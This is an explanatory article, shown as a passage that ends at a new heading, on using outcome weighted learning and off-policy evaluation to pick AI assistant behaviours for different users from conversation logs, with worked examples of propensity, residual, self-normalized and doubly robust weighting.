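# Choosing an AI assistant's behaviour for each kind of user from logged data: outcome weighted learning and its limits

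## The problem: what a log can say about behaviours a user did not receive

Outcome weighted learning is a statistical method from precision medicine, which fits treatments to individual patients. It uses records of past patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes to search for the treatment rule that would give the best average outcome if applied to everyone. The operator of an AI assistant has similar records in its conversation logs, which contain some information about each user and how the assistant behaved, and often a final mark of approval or disapproval. Whether the same method can choose a behaviour for each kind of user depends largely on how those logs were produced.

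The medical problem arises when doctors have two reasonable treatments and no guideline for choosing between them. In inflammatory bowel disease, an example from *Outcome Weighted Learning* (Kosorok, Freeman and Leete, 2021), a doctor can begin gently and escalate or begin aggressively, and both approaches work. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which patients in hospital with acute heart failure then develop kidney injury. Diuretics relieve their congestion but also reduce the blood volume that keeps the organs supplied, and doctors are often unsure how much to give. An individualized treatment rule is a function that takes a patient's recorded characteristics and returns one treatment.

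For an assistant, behaviours such as a short answer or a worked explanation take the place of treatments, and a tailored rule, which returns one behaviour for each kind of user, takes the place of the treatment rule. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach, built on a language model, that chose at every turn whether to call a tool (web search, code or email) and whether to reply concisely or in detail. Seven students used it and rated 280 of its replies. The researchers estimated that always calling a tool would have raised the average score, but that users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities would have done worse. Seven people are too few to establish much, but a pattern like this is the reason to want a tailored rule.

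### Potential outcomes and the logging policy

Suppose a user asked a question and got a short answer. The choice of behaviour depends on both the outcome that followed and the one that would have followed a worked explanation, but the log holds only the first. Statisticians call both of these potential outcomes, and R(a) stands for the outcome under behaviour a. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) points out that the missing outcome separates this problem from ordinary supervised learning, where every example comes with its right answer. An advertising log, for example, shows whether a user clicked the ad on the page, but contains nothing about the ads the system passed over.

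More data will not fill this gap for any single user, but a log can be used to estimate averages. The value of a rule is the average outcome if everyone in the population were treated according to the rule, V(d) = E[ R(d(X)) ], where X is what the log records about a user and d(X) is the behaviour that rule d assigns to that user. Gutman and colleagues argue that this is also the sensible target in practice, since nobody can hope to estimate the true effect for each patient, but a rule that beats current practice on average is still worth having. The estimate of a rule's value has to be unbiased. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* that a biased estimate can rank candidate rules wrongly, so that the search selects an inferior one.

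The bias, when there is one, usually comes from the logging policy, which is the process that chose the logged behaviours. It may be a coin toss, a doctor's judgement, a user's pick from a menu or a piece of software. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service whose current recommender fills the top slot on each user's home page. The firm wants to know how a candidate recommender would have done, but it only has data from the current one. Estimating the value of one policy from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation.

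Some assistants have had logging policies that were far from random. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a router that sent each ChatGPT request to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request from the user. OpenAI trained the router partly on how often users switched models and which responses they preferred. In logs from such a system, the slower model has most of the hard questions, so a plain comparison of the two models' ratings would partly compare hard questions with easy ones.

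The propensity makes a correction possible. It is the probability that the logging policy gave behaviour a to a user in recorded context x, and is usually written p(a|x).

### A log of 2,000 users

Suppose a log covers 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts. Each asked one question and got either a worked explanation or a short answer, and the recorded outcome is whether the user gave a thumbs-up. The logging policy gave explanations to four in five novices and short answers to four in five experts.

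| Users | Behaviour | Number served | Thumbs-up | Rate | Propensity | Thumbs-up after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Explanation | 800 | 480 | 60% | 0.8 | 600 |
| Novices | Short answer | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.2 | 400 |
| Experts | Explanation | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.2 | 500 |
| Experts | Short answer | 800 | 560 | 70% | 0.8 | 700 |

Explanations got a thumbs-up from 580 of 1,000 users (58%), and short answers got one from 640 of 1,000 (64%). An operator who looked only at these two rates would switch everyone to short answers and expect a thumbs-up rate of 64%.

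The switch would be a mistake because short answers do worse than explanations among novices, 40% against 60%. Short answers look good overall because 800 of the 1,000 people who received them were experts, who are generally easier to please in this log. Expertise is a confounder because it affects both which behaviour the assistant served and how the interaction turned out.

This also happens in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure for 83% of another 350. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors knew the size of the stones and mostly gave the milder procedure to patients with small ones, who tend to recover anyway.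 If each treatment had gone to all 700 patients, the same success rates by stone size would give overall rates of about 83% for surgery and 78% for the milder procedure.

Inverse propensity weighting makes this correction by dividing each recorded outcome by its propensity. A novice who got a short answer had a propensity of 0.2, so her outcome counts five times, once for herself and four times for novices who got an explanation instead. A novice who got an explanation counts 1.25 times. The last column of the table holds the results, and the value of any rule is the sum of the rows that agree with it, divided by 2,000:

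- Explanations for everyone: (600 + 500) / 2,000 = 55%.
- Short answers for everyone: (400 + 700) / 2,000 = 55%.
- Explanations for novices, short answers for experts: (600 + 700) / 2,000 = 65%.
- Short answers for novices, explanations for experts: (400 + 500) / 2,000 = 45%.

So the six-point lead of short answers was entirely due to who received them. If everyone received the same behaviour, neither would do better than the other, and the gain comes from matching the behaviour to the user. This differs from the kidney stone example, where surgery had better results in both groups and there was no reason to tailor the treatment.

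The tailored rule gains less over current practice. The log has 1,220 thumbs-up from 2,000 users, or 61%, because the logging policy already matched most users to the behaviour that suited them. The tailored rule would raise this by four percentage points, while an operator who trusted the raw rates and moved everyone to short answers would lower it by six. Sampling error also matters at this scale. With the row sizes in the table, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for either uniform policy and about 1.2 for the tailored rule. The tailored rule's error is smaller because the logging policy had already given 1,600 users the behaviour the rule would choose.

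### The identity behind the weights

The arithmetic rests on an identity that holds for any number of behaviours and any recorded characteristics:

V(d) = E[ R 1(A = d(X)) / p(A|X) ]

Here A is the behaviour the user received, R is the recorded outcome, and 1(A = d(X)) equals 1 if the behaviour agrees with the rule and 0 otherwise. The left side describes what would happen if the rule chose the behaviour for every user. Everything on the right side is in the log, provided the propensities are known. The proof starts from the right side and takes four steps.

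First, the indicator is zero unless A = d(X). Where it is 1, the recorded outcome R is the potential outcome under the behaviour that the rule picks, so R(d(X)) can replace R, and d(X) can replace A in the propensity:

E[ R(d(X)) 1(A = d(X)) / p(d(X)|X) ]

Second, an average over all users equals an average of the averages within each recorded context. Within one context X is fixed, so d(X) and the propensity are constants and can move outside the inner average:

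E[ E[ R(d(X)) 1(A = d(X)) | X ] / p(d(X)|X) ]

Third, suppose that within a context the logging policy's choice has nothing to do with the potential outcomes. The inner average of a product then splits into a product of averages, and the average of the indicator is simply the probability that A = d(X):

E[ E[ R(d(X)) | X ] p(d(X)|X) / p(d(X)|X) ]

Fourth, the two propensities cancel, as long as they are not zero, leaving E[ E[ R(d(X)) | X ] ]. This equals E[ R(d(X)) ], the value of the rule.

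Qian and Murphy (2011) reach the same result in *Performance Guarantees for Individualized Treatment Rules* by a change of distribution. In a trial, the probability of seeing a patient with characteristics x, treatment a and response r is the product of three factors: the probability of x, the propensity p(a|x), and the probability of r given x and a. If the rule d assigned the treatments, only the propensity would change, to 1 where a = d(x) and to 0 elsewhere. The ratio of the new distribution to the old one is therefore 1(a = d(x)) / p(a|x), which is the weight.

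They also write the value as E[ Q(X, d(X)) ], where Q(x, a) is the mean outcome of people with characteristics x who received a. In the example this is half of 60% plus half of 70%, again 65%. With two kinds of user, both forms are equally easy to compute. With fifty recorded characteristics, hardly any two users have the same characteristics, so the means have to come from a fitted model, whereas the weighted form needs no model of outcomes. The weighted form also makes it possible to search for the best rule with a classifier, which is the method called outcome weighted learning.

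*A General Theory of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026), like other papers, also writes the value as E[ R | A = d(X) ], the average outcome among people whose treatment happened to agree with the rule. This shorthand can mislead readers who are used to working with logs. The two expressions are equal in a trial that gives each of two treatments to half of the patients, whatever their characteristics. They differ in the log above, where the shorthand gives the raw 58% for the rule "explanations for everyone".

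Bottou and colleagues tested the weighting on the Bing search engine's ad placement system, which showed an ad above the search results only if its score cleared a minimum called the reserve. For five weeks they multiplied the reserves by a random number on part of the traffic and recorded that number, which gave them 22 million result pages with known propensities. By reweighting these pages, they estimated how many ads, how many clicks and how much revenue a page would have brought with other reserves. They also lowered the reserves by about 18% on a second, equally large slice of traffic, and the results measured there closely matched the estimates. This is good evidence for the method under favourable conditions, since the researchers controlled the randomisation themselves.

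### What the identity takes for granted

The proof used three assumptions openly and a fourth one in its notation.

The first step used consistency, the assumption that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the behaviour named in the log. This requires each name to refer to one well-defined behaviour. If "worked explanation" covers both a patient walk-through of the problem and two pages of boilerplate, R(explanation) has no single meaning.

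When we write a user's outcome as R(a), we also assume that other users' treatments don't affect it. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, say this fails for vaccination, because one person's vaccine protects the neighbours. Douglas and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot, but doubtful for feeds with many slots or for social platforms. If a log treats each conversation as a separate case, we must also assume that a user's earlier conversations don't affect the outcomes of later ones. This can fail too, since last week's explanation may be why a short answer is enough today.

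The cancelling at the fourth step needs overlap, which means that every behaviour must have a positive probability in every context where the rule might use it. The smallest propensity in the example is 0.2, well above zero. If the logging policy had never given a novice a short answer, the second row of the table would have no users to weight up to a thousand.

The third step makes the strongest assumption, that no unrecorded confounder exists. Random assignment guarantees this. The assumption holds by construction in the setting of Douglas and colleagues, because the designer draws the behaviours at random with chosen probabilities. The design of a clinical trial also fixes the propensities. Elsewhere, analysts have to estimate them from the log, and Strehl and colleagues show that this can work even when the behaviours were not randomised. For example, a system that shows everyone ad a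 on one day and ad b on the next is equivalent, on average, to one that picks between them with even odds, provided that the visitors and their tastes are alike on both days.

That proviso cannot be checked from the log alone. Gutman and colleagues note that no test on the data can establish that there are no hidden confounders, and that the bias from one can persist however large the sample grows. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes how this bias enters language model logs when users choose the model themselves. For example, a reader who likes concise prose chooses a model known for it and also rates its summaries more generously. Unless the log records that taste, the concise model will seem better than it is, because its ratings come from readers who were already inclined to like it.

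Weighting removes only the confounding due to variables the log records. If the log in the example had no column for expertise, every propensity would be 0.5, because half of all users got each behaviour, and every outcome would count twice. The estimates would then be 2 × 580 / 2,000, or 58%, for giving everyone explanations and 64% for giving everyone short answers. These are the raw rates again, and the operator could not tell from the reduced log that anything was wrong.

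The identity holds for any outcome recorded as R, whether or not it is the right one to measure. The 65% in the example is an estimate of thumbs-up only. A thumbs-up is a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for the result one cares about, which for a novice may be whether she understood the answer. Bottou and colleagues faced the same problem with advertising revenue, which a search engine can easily raise for a while by annoying its users. They recommend measuring user and advertiser satisfaction as well. An operator who wants to know whether novices learned anything needs to record that too, for example through the result of a later exercise. The same weights would apply to that outcome, but a different rule might score best.

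## How outcome weighted learning finds a rule

The identity in the last section gives the value of one rule at a time. With two kinds of user and two behaviours, there are only four rules, and an operator can score them all. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,024 kinds of user and 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits, so the operator needs a way to search without listing every rule. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2012) showed that this search is equivalent to a classification problem, in which software learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes. The paper's method, outcome weighted learning (OWL), can therefore use existing classification software.

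### From value to weighted error

Let A = 1 stand for a worked explanation and A = −1 for a short answer. A user's logged behaviour either agrees with a rule d or disagrees with it, so 1(A = d(X)) = 1 − 1(A ≠ d(X)). With this substitution the identity becomes

V(d) = E[ R / p(A|X) ] − E[ R 1(A ≠ d(X)) / p(A|X) ]

The first term is the sum of the values of the two uniform rules, which in the example is 55% + 55% = 110%. Only the second term depends on d, so the rule with the highest value is the one that makes this term smallest. The second term is the error of a classifier that predicts, from a user's characteristics, which behaviour she received, with a penalty of R / p(A|X) for each wrong prediction.

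Predicting what the logging policy did can lead to a good rule because the errors are weighted by outcome. Kosorok and colleagues explain that every group contains some people who received each treatment, so any rule will misclassify somebody. The total penalty is smallest when the errors fall on the people with the worse outcomes.

In the example, users who gave no thumbs-up have a weight of zero. The novices' weights add up to 600 for explanations and 400 for short answers. Giving novices explanations therefore adds 400 to the total weighted error and giving them short answers adds 600, so the classifier picks explanations. The experts' weights add up to 500 for explanations and 700 for short answers, so it picks short answers for them. The rule's error is (400 + 500) / 2,000 = 45%, and 110% − 45% is the 65% found before.

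Without the division by propensity, the novices' weights would be 480 for explanations and 80 for short answers. The classifier would still pick explanations, but only because the logging policy gave them often enough. Suppose instead that 200 novices got explanations and 800 got short answers, with the same success rates. Explanations now have 120 thumbs-up and short answers have 320, so a classifier weighted by outcome alone picks short answers, despite their lower success rate. Dividing by the new propensities gives 120/0.2 = 600 for explanations and 320/0.8 = 400 for short answers, so the classifier picks explanations again. At these success rates, weighting by outcome alone picks the wrong behaviour whenever fewer than 40% of novices received explanations.

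### The hinge loss and the support vector machine

When the log records many characteristics, it is convenient to write a rule as the sign of a score f(X). The assistant gives an explanation when the score is positive and a short answer when it is negative, and the rule misclassifies a user when A f(X) is negative. The weighted error is hard to minimize in this form because it jumps by a user's whole weight when that user's score crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, so its slope does not show how to adjust f. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015) note in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly.

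OWL replaces the error count with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − A f(X)). This is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. It equals 1 at a score of zero and rises in a straight line as the score moves further in the wrong direction. The hinge loss is convex, so a search that reaches a low point has reached the lowest one. OWL then minimizes

(1/n) Σ [ R_i / p(A_i|X_i) ] max(0, 1 − A_i f(X_i)) + λ‖f‖²

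over the n people in the data. The last term penalizes complicated scores, and the analyst chooses its strength λ, usually by trying several values on data held back from the fit.

Apart from the weights, this is the support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. For a linear score f(x) = β·x + β₀, Kosorok and colleagues write the problem as

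minimize ½‖β‖² + κ Σ (R_i / p_i) ξ_i, subject to A_i f(X_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

ξ_i measures how far person i falls short of the margin, p_i means p(A_i|X_i), and a large κ has the same effect as a small λ. An equivalent form of the problem gives each person a coefficient α_i between 0 and κR_i/p_i. A new user's score is then a constant plus the sum, over everyone in the log, of α_i A_i times the similarity between that user and person i. The weight therefore limits how much one logged conversation can affect the boundary. In the original log, the cap for a novice who liked a short answer is four times the cap for one who liked an explanation. The linear version measures similarity by the inner product of two people's characteristics. With another similarity function, called a kernel, the same calculation produces curved boundaries.

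### Which losses lead to the right rule

An operator wants a rule with a high value, so it matters whether minimising the hinge loss leads to the same rule as maximising the value. In the example, f gives every novice the same score c, and their total hinge loss is 600 max(0, 1 − c) + 400 max(0, 1 + c). Between −1 and 1 this equals 1,000 − 200c, which falls as c increases. Above 1 it equals 400(1 + c), which rises. The minimum is at c = 1, a positive score, so novices get explanations. For any other pair of unequal weights, the minimum is at 1 or −1, whichever has the larger weight.

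Zhao, Zeng and colleagues proved in general that, with unlimited data and a free choice of f, minimizing the substitute loss gives the rule with the highest value. This property is called Fisher consistency.

Under the general theory that Wang published in March 2026, a loss for two treatments is Fisher consistent for OWL exactly when it is Fisher consistent for ordinary classification. A convex loss T meets this condition if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. If the mean outcomes in some context are μ₁ and μ₋₁, the expected loss at score f is μ₁T(f) + μ₋₁T(−f), and its slope at f = 0 is T′(0)(μ₁ − μ₋₁). When T′(0) is negative, moving the score from zero towards the better treatment therefore lowers the expected loss. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses all meet the condition.

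The two losses give different guarantees for a rule whose loss is close to the minimum. With the hinge loss, the rule's value is below the best possible value by at most the excess, meaning the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum. With the squared hinge loss, the shortfall can be as large as √(M × excess), where M is an upper bound on μ₁ + μ₋₁. In the example, M is 1.2, the sum of the experts' 50% and 70%. If the excess is 0.01, the rule is guaranteed to be within 1 percentage point of the best for the hinge loss and within 11 points for the squared hinge loss. But the two losses are on different scales, so this comparison alone isn't enough to choose between them.

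Wang also gives bounds on how fast the excess loss shrinks as the sample size n grows. If the ideal score is as smooth as the kernel requires, the bound is proportional to n^(−1/2) for convex losses and n^(−1/3) for bounded losses that are not convex. Halving the bound then takes four times as much data for convex losses and eight times as much for the others, however many characteristics the log records. If the analyst can assume only that the first derivatives of the ideal score are square-integrable, the bound for a convex loss with one common kernel is proportional to n^(−1/(m+1)) for m characteristics. With nine characteristics, halving that bound would take about a thousand times as much data. These are upper bounds, so a method may do better in practice. A follow-up, *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026), derives convergence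 rates for networks with one hidden layer.

### Modelling outcomes first

The main alternative to OWL is Q-learning, which fits a regression model for the mean outcome Q(x, a) and then picks the treatment with the higher predicted outcome. *Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial* calls this an indirect method, because the rule is a by-product of the predictions. The paper also describes A-learning, which models only the difference between the treatments. In the novice and expert example, Q-learning would compare 60% with 40% and 50% with 70%, and return the same rule as OWL.

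The methods can choose different rules when a model has to generalize across many kinds of user, because accurate prediction and correct choice are different goals. Suppose a log has three equally large groups of users, with 0, 3 and 5 earlier sessions. Compared with short answers, explanations raise the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 55% in the first two groups and lower it from 80% to 30% in the third. The differences are +5, +5 and −50 points, and a straight line fitted to them by least squares predicts +14, −17 and −37. Q-learning with this model would give the middle group short answers, although explanations work better for them. A simple linear rule would choose correctly for all three groups by giving explanations to users with up to four sessions and short answers to the rest. Zhao, Laber and colleagues (2019) describe this general weakness in *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning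 for individualized treatment rules using observational data*. If the linear outcome model is wrong, Q-learning need not converge to the best linear rule.

Minimizing the weighted error itself over all linear rules would find the cut-off at four sessions, but minimizing the hinge loss with a linear score does not. With no penalty on f, the hinge loss is lowest when the three groups score 1, −0.2 and −1, so the middle group gets short answers again. Fisher consistency guarantees the right rule only when f can take any form, and here f must be linear. Kitagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, stress that guarantees for substitute losses depend on a set of classifiers rich enough to contain the best one. Here even that is not enough, because the linear score misses the best rule even though that rule is linear. A kernel that allows a curved score would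 solve the problem, but the resulting rule would be harder to explain.

Learning a rule directly therefore gives OWL less of an advantage over regression than it might seem. OWL needs no model of outcomes, but Kosorok and colleagues acknowledge that regression may use the data more efficiently when the analyst knows the form of that model. Wang compared OWL with Q-learning, a regression method, in simulated trials with 50 patient characteristics and a benefit that changed abruptly from one patient to another. After training on 100 patients, each method chose the wrong treatment for about 41% of new patients. With 400 patients, the error rate was 38% for OWL and 34% for Q-learning.

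### Two defects of outcome weights

OWL has two known defects that hurt it in small samples. The first is that adding a constant to everyone's outcome can change the fitted rule. Adding c to every outcome adds c to the estimated value of every rule on average across samples, which leaves their order unchanged. But in a particular sample, chance may give one behaviour to slightly more users than its propensity implies, and a large constant magnifies the effect of this imbalance.

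Adding the same number to every outcome can change the rule. In the novice example, the known propensities are 0.8 for explanations and 0.2 for short answers, but chance might give explanations to 790 novices and short answers to 210. More than one log in five would have 790 or fewer explanations. At the usual success rates, the weights are 592.5 for explanations and 420 for short answers, so the rule still correctly chooses explanations. If a missing thumbs-up is recorded as 3 and a thumbs-up as 4, instead of 0 and 1, the weights become 3,555 for explanations and 3,570 for short answers, and the rule switches to short answers. Using the observed shares of 0.79 and 0.21 as propensities would prevent this here, but this isn't possible once hardly any two users have the same characteristics.

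OWL requires outcomes of zero or more, because a negative weight would reverse the sign of the hinge loss and make the optimization problem non-convex. Analysts therefore often have to add a constant to every outcome, for example when the outcome is a change in a test score, which can be negative. The problem doesn't determine how large the constant should be.

The second defect follows from the same requirement. When no weight is negative, a rule can reduce its weighted error to zero by agreeing with every behaviour in the log. Suppose the log records enough detail, such as the exact time of each request, to tell all 2,000 users apart. A flexible enough rule can then reproduce the behaviour each user received. Its estimated value is (600 + 400 + 500 + 700) / 2,000 = 110%, which is higher than the tailored rule's 65% but impossible for a thumbs-up rate. Copying the log is especially pointless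 in a randomized trial, because the behaviours were assigned at random.

In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020) traced a related failure in large neural networks to the lack of a property they call action-stability. An objective is action-stable if the same prediction is best whichever action was logged. Modelling outcomes has this property, because the true mean outcomes are the best prediction whatever action the user received. An objective that weights logged actions by their outcomes lacks it, because for a user who appears once with a positive outcome, the best choice is whatever action that user received. In their experiments, networks that modelled outcomes performed significantly better than networks that optimized the policy directly. This matters for assistants because their operators would probably fit a rule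 with a large model.

### Weighting by residuals

Zhou and colleagues dealt with both defects by weighting each person by a residual, R − g(X), where g(X) is a prediction of the outcome from characteristics alone, without the treatment. They call the method residual weighted learning. It rests on the fact that subtracting any function of X changes the expected weighted error of every rule by the same amount:

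E[ (R − g(X)) 1(A ≠ d(X)) / p(A|X) ] = E[ R 1(A ≠ d(X)) / p(A|X) ] − E[ g(X) ]

The best rule is therefore the same for any g. A poor choice of g only makes the estimates noisier, whereas a poor outcome model in Q-learning can lead to the wrong rule.

The g that minimizes the variance depends on the rule the analyst is still looking for. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues use the midpoint between the two mean outcomes, g(x) = [ Q(x, 1) + Q(x, −1) ] / 2. They estimate it with a regression that omits the treatment as a predictor and weights each person by 1 / (2p(A|X)). The weights are necessary because a plain average is closer to the mean outcome of whichever treatment was more common. Among the novices in the original log, the plain average is 56% and the midpoint is 50%.

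With a midpoint of 50%, a novice's thumbs-up counts as +0.5 and its absence as −0.5. For the 800 novices who got explanations, this gives 480 × 0.5 − 320 × 0.5 = 80, which becomes +100 after division by 0.8. For the 200 who got short answers, it gives 80 × 0.5 − 120 × 0.5 = −20, which becomes −100 after division by 0.2. The experts' midpoint is 60%, and the same arithmetic gives +100 for short answers and −100 for explanations. Subtracting the midpoint keeps the gap between the behaviours at 200 in each group, but removes the large amount that both behaviours shared and the effect of experts being easier to please in general.

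Adding a constant to every outcome now raises g by the same constant and leaves the residuals unchanged. Copying the log also no longer raises a rule's estimated value. The residual estimate of that value is the average of g, here 55%, plus the sum of the weights that agree with the rule, divided by 2,000. For a rule that copies everything, the four weights sum to zero, so the estimate is 55%. For the tailored rule, it is 55% + 200/2,000 = 65%.

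Negative weights bring back the problem with the hinge loss. Zhou and colleagues switched to a smoothed ramp loss, which levels off at 2 and so also limits the influence of outliers. This loss is not convex, so their algorithm solves a series of convex problems and may find only a local minimum. Wang's version treats a negative weight on one treatment as a positive weight on the other, so the loss can stay convex. For example, a novice who disliked a short answer counts as evidence for explanations, with a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

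In Wang's simulated trials with 100 patients, OWL chose the wrong treatment for 41% of patients, compared with 36% for the residual method of Zhou and colleagues. With 400 patients, the error rates were 38% and 34%, and the residual method matched Q-learning. Wang's best variants, which also used residuals, chose the wrong treatment for about 33% of patients at both trial sizes.

### Propensity overfitting and self-normalized weights

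Computer scientists found the same defect when learning from the logs of search engines and advertising systems. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named it propensity overfitting. A rule's score improves because the sum of the weights changes, whatever the outcomes are, whereas in ordinary overfitting the rule fits accidental patterns in the outcomes.

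Their example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the logging policy picks outputs uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. The correct output has a loss of −2 and every other output a loss of −1, where lower is better. If no input appears twice in the log, a rule that copies the logged outputs has an estimated loss of −k or lower. With a thousand outputs, that is −1,000 or lower, although no rule's true loss can be below −2. Adding 2 to every loss does not fix the problem, because avoiding the logged outputs then lowers the estimated loss, whereas copying them did before. The losses become 0 and 1, and any rule that avoids all the logged outputs has an estimated loss of zero, the same as the best rule.

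Their repair divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights:

V_SN(d) = Σ [ R_i 1(A_i = d(X_i)) / p_i ] / Σ [ 1(A_i = d(X_i)) / p_i ]

The result is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes, so it always lies within their range, and adding a constant to every outcome raises the estimate by that constant. The estimate has some bias in small samples, but this vanishes as the log grows. The denominator divided by n averages 1 for any fixed rule. Zhou and colleagues call this quantity the "treatment matching factor" and interpret a value well above 1 as a sign that the rule is copying the logged choices.

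The table compares three rules on the original log. The second and third assume that the log contains enough detail to tell all users apart.

| Rule | Matching factor | Plain weights | Residual weights | Self-normalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for novices, short answers for experts | 1.0 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Copy every logged behaviour | 2.0 | 110% | 55% | 55% |
| Copy it for users who gave a thumbs-up, reverse it for the others | 1.1 | 110% | 104% | 100% |

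Both repairs expose the second rule but not the third, which overfits by exploiting the outcomes themselves. If the extra detail is unrelated to what users like, no rule can really exceed 65%. An analyst still has to guard against overfitting with a penalty such as λ and with data held back for testing.

Swaminathan and Joachims measured the damage on four classification datasets in which they knew the right labels. They trained a weak logging policy on 5% of the labels, recorded its guesses and their losses, and trained new rules from those records alone. On the TMC dataset, which has 22 possible labels, the plain method got 2.2 labels wrong per test item when they shifted the losses by a constant to make them all negative. It got 17.3 wrong, worse than random guessing, when they made the losses all positive, and the average weight of the fitted rule fell to zero. The self-normalized method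 got 2.1 wrong in both cases, with average weights of about 0.94. It still needed a penalty on the variance of the estimate, an idea from their earlier paper, *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015). Without that penalty it got 3.6 wrong, slightly more than the logging policy.

Self-normalization is similar to using residuals. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples it is equivalent to subtracting one fixed baseline, the value of the rule under evaluation, from every outcome. The baseline that minimizes the variance is usually a different number, which an analyst can estimate from the log. Using it instead makes little difference in the example, where the standard error for the rule "explanations for everyone" is about 2.6 percentage points with plain weights and 2.0 with either baseline. Jeunen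 and Gupta expect a larger gain when the rule and the logging policy differ greatly. Residuals are more flexible than either method because their baseline varies with the user's characteristics.

Self-normalization can also inflate a policy's estimated value. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a system whose actions are numbers drawn uniformly from a limited range. A learned policy can choose actions at the edge of that range or beyond, where the log has no data. This shrinks the sum of the weights, which is the estimate's denominator, so the estimate goes up.

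### Doubly robust weights

Everything so far has taken the propensities as known. If an analyst has to estimate them, a wrong propensity model distorts every weight. Huang, Goldberg and Xu, in *Multicategory individualized treatment regime using outcome weighted learning*, extended OWL to unknown propensities, and also to negative outcomes and more than two treatments, which an assistant with several behaviours would need. Zhao, Laber and colleagues added a safeguard against a wrong model. Their method, efficient augmentation and relaxation learning (EARL), combines an estimated propensity p̂(a|x) with an estimated outcome model Q̂(x, a). It gives every person one weight for each treatment:

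W_a = R 1(A = a) / p̂(a|X) − [ ( 1(A = a) − p̂(a|X) ) / p̂(a|X) ] Q̂(X, a)

Rearranging the terms makes it easier to see what the formula does:

W_a = Q̂(X, a) + 1(A = a) [ R − Q̂(X, a) ] / p̂(a|X)

Each weight starts from the model's prediction for treatment a. If the person received a, the weight also includes the prediction's error, scaled up by the inverse of the propensity to stand for similar people who did not receive it. EARL then fits a score by minimizing the average of

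|W₁| φ( sgn(W₁) f(X) ) + |W₋₁| φ( −sgn(W₋₁) f(X) )

plus the usual penalty λ‖f‖². Here φ is the hinge loss or another convex loss, and sgn is the sign, so a negative weight again counts in favour of the other treatment. OWL is the special case with known propensities, the hinge loss and an outcome model that always predicts zero.

The weights are doubly robust: if either the propensity model or the outcome model is right, the average of W_a in each context is the true mean outcome, and the method converges to the best rule. For example, the true propensities for novices in the reversed log are 0.2 for explanations and 0.8 for short answers. In this example, the wrong propensity model gives each behaviour a probability of 0.5, and the wrong outcome model predicts a 20% thumbs-up rate for both.

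| Propensity model | Outcome model | Average weight, explanation | Average weight, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60% | 40% |
| Right | Wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36% | 52% |

With both models wrong, the rule gives novices short answers, and more data will not correct it. The size of the mistake follows from the formula. In any context, the average of W_a misses the true mean outcome by

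( Q̂ − Q )( p̂ − p ) / p̂

This is a product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either error is zero and small if both are small. For explanations it is (0.2 − 0.6)(0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = −24 points. The product also helps when both models converge to the truth, but slowly. If each error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), the product shrinks as n^(−1/2), so an analyst can use flexible models for both. Zhao, Laber and colleagues fit the two models on one part of the data and the rule on the rest, then swap the parts and average the results, to keep the models' chance errors from affecting the rule.

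Their simulations, with ten characteristics and between 200 and 10,000 people, are less reassuring than the theory. EARL generally beat OWL, and Q-learning did best when its model was right but could do badly otherwise. A wrong outcome model hurt EARL more than a wrong propensity model did, even though in theory EARL should work if only one of the two is wrong. This is probably because some propensities were close to zero, which gave a few people enormous weights that the wrong outcome model could not offset. In the harshest test, the researchers assigned everyone a propensity of 0.025. When the outcome model was also wrong, the rules were unsatisfactory even with 10,000 people.

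Double robustness also protects only against errors in modelling what the log records. If something unrecorded influenced both the behaviour and the outcome, the rule can still be wrong even when both models fit the recorded data perfectly. A version of the method for this case uses an instrumental variable, something that changed which behaviour a user received and affected the outcome only through that behaviour.

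## What counts as treatment, patient and outcome in an AI assistant

An assistant writes a new text for almost every user, unlike a drug, which has the same contents in every packet. An operator using OWL therefore has to decide what counts as the treatment. The operator also has to decide which characteristics may define a kind of user. A bad choice in either case can ruin the estimates even when every propensity is correct.

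### A menu of behaviours

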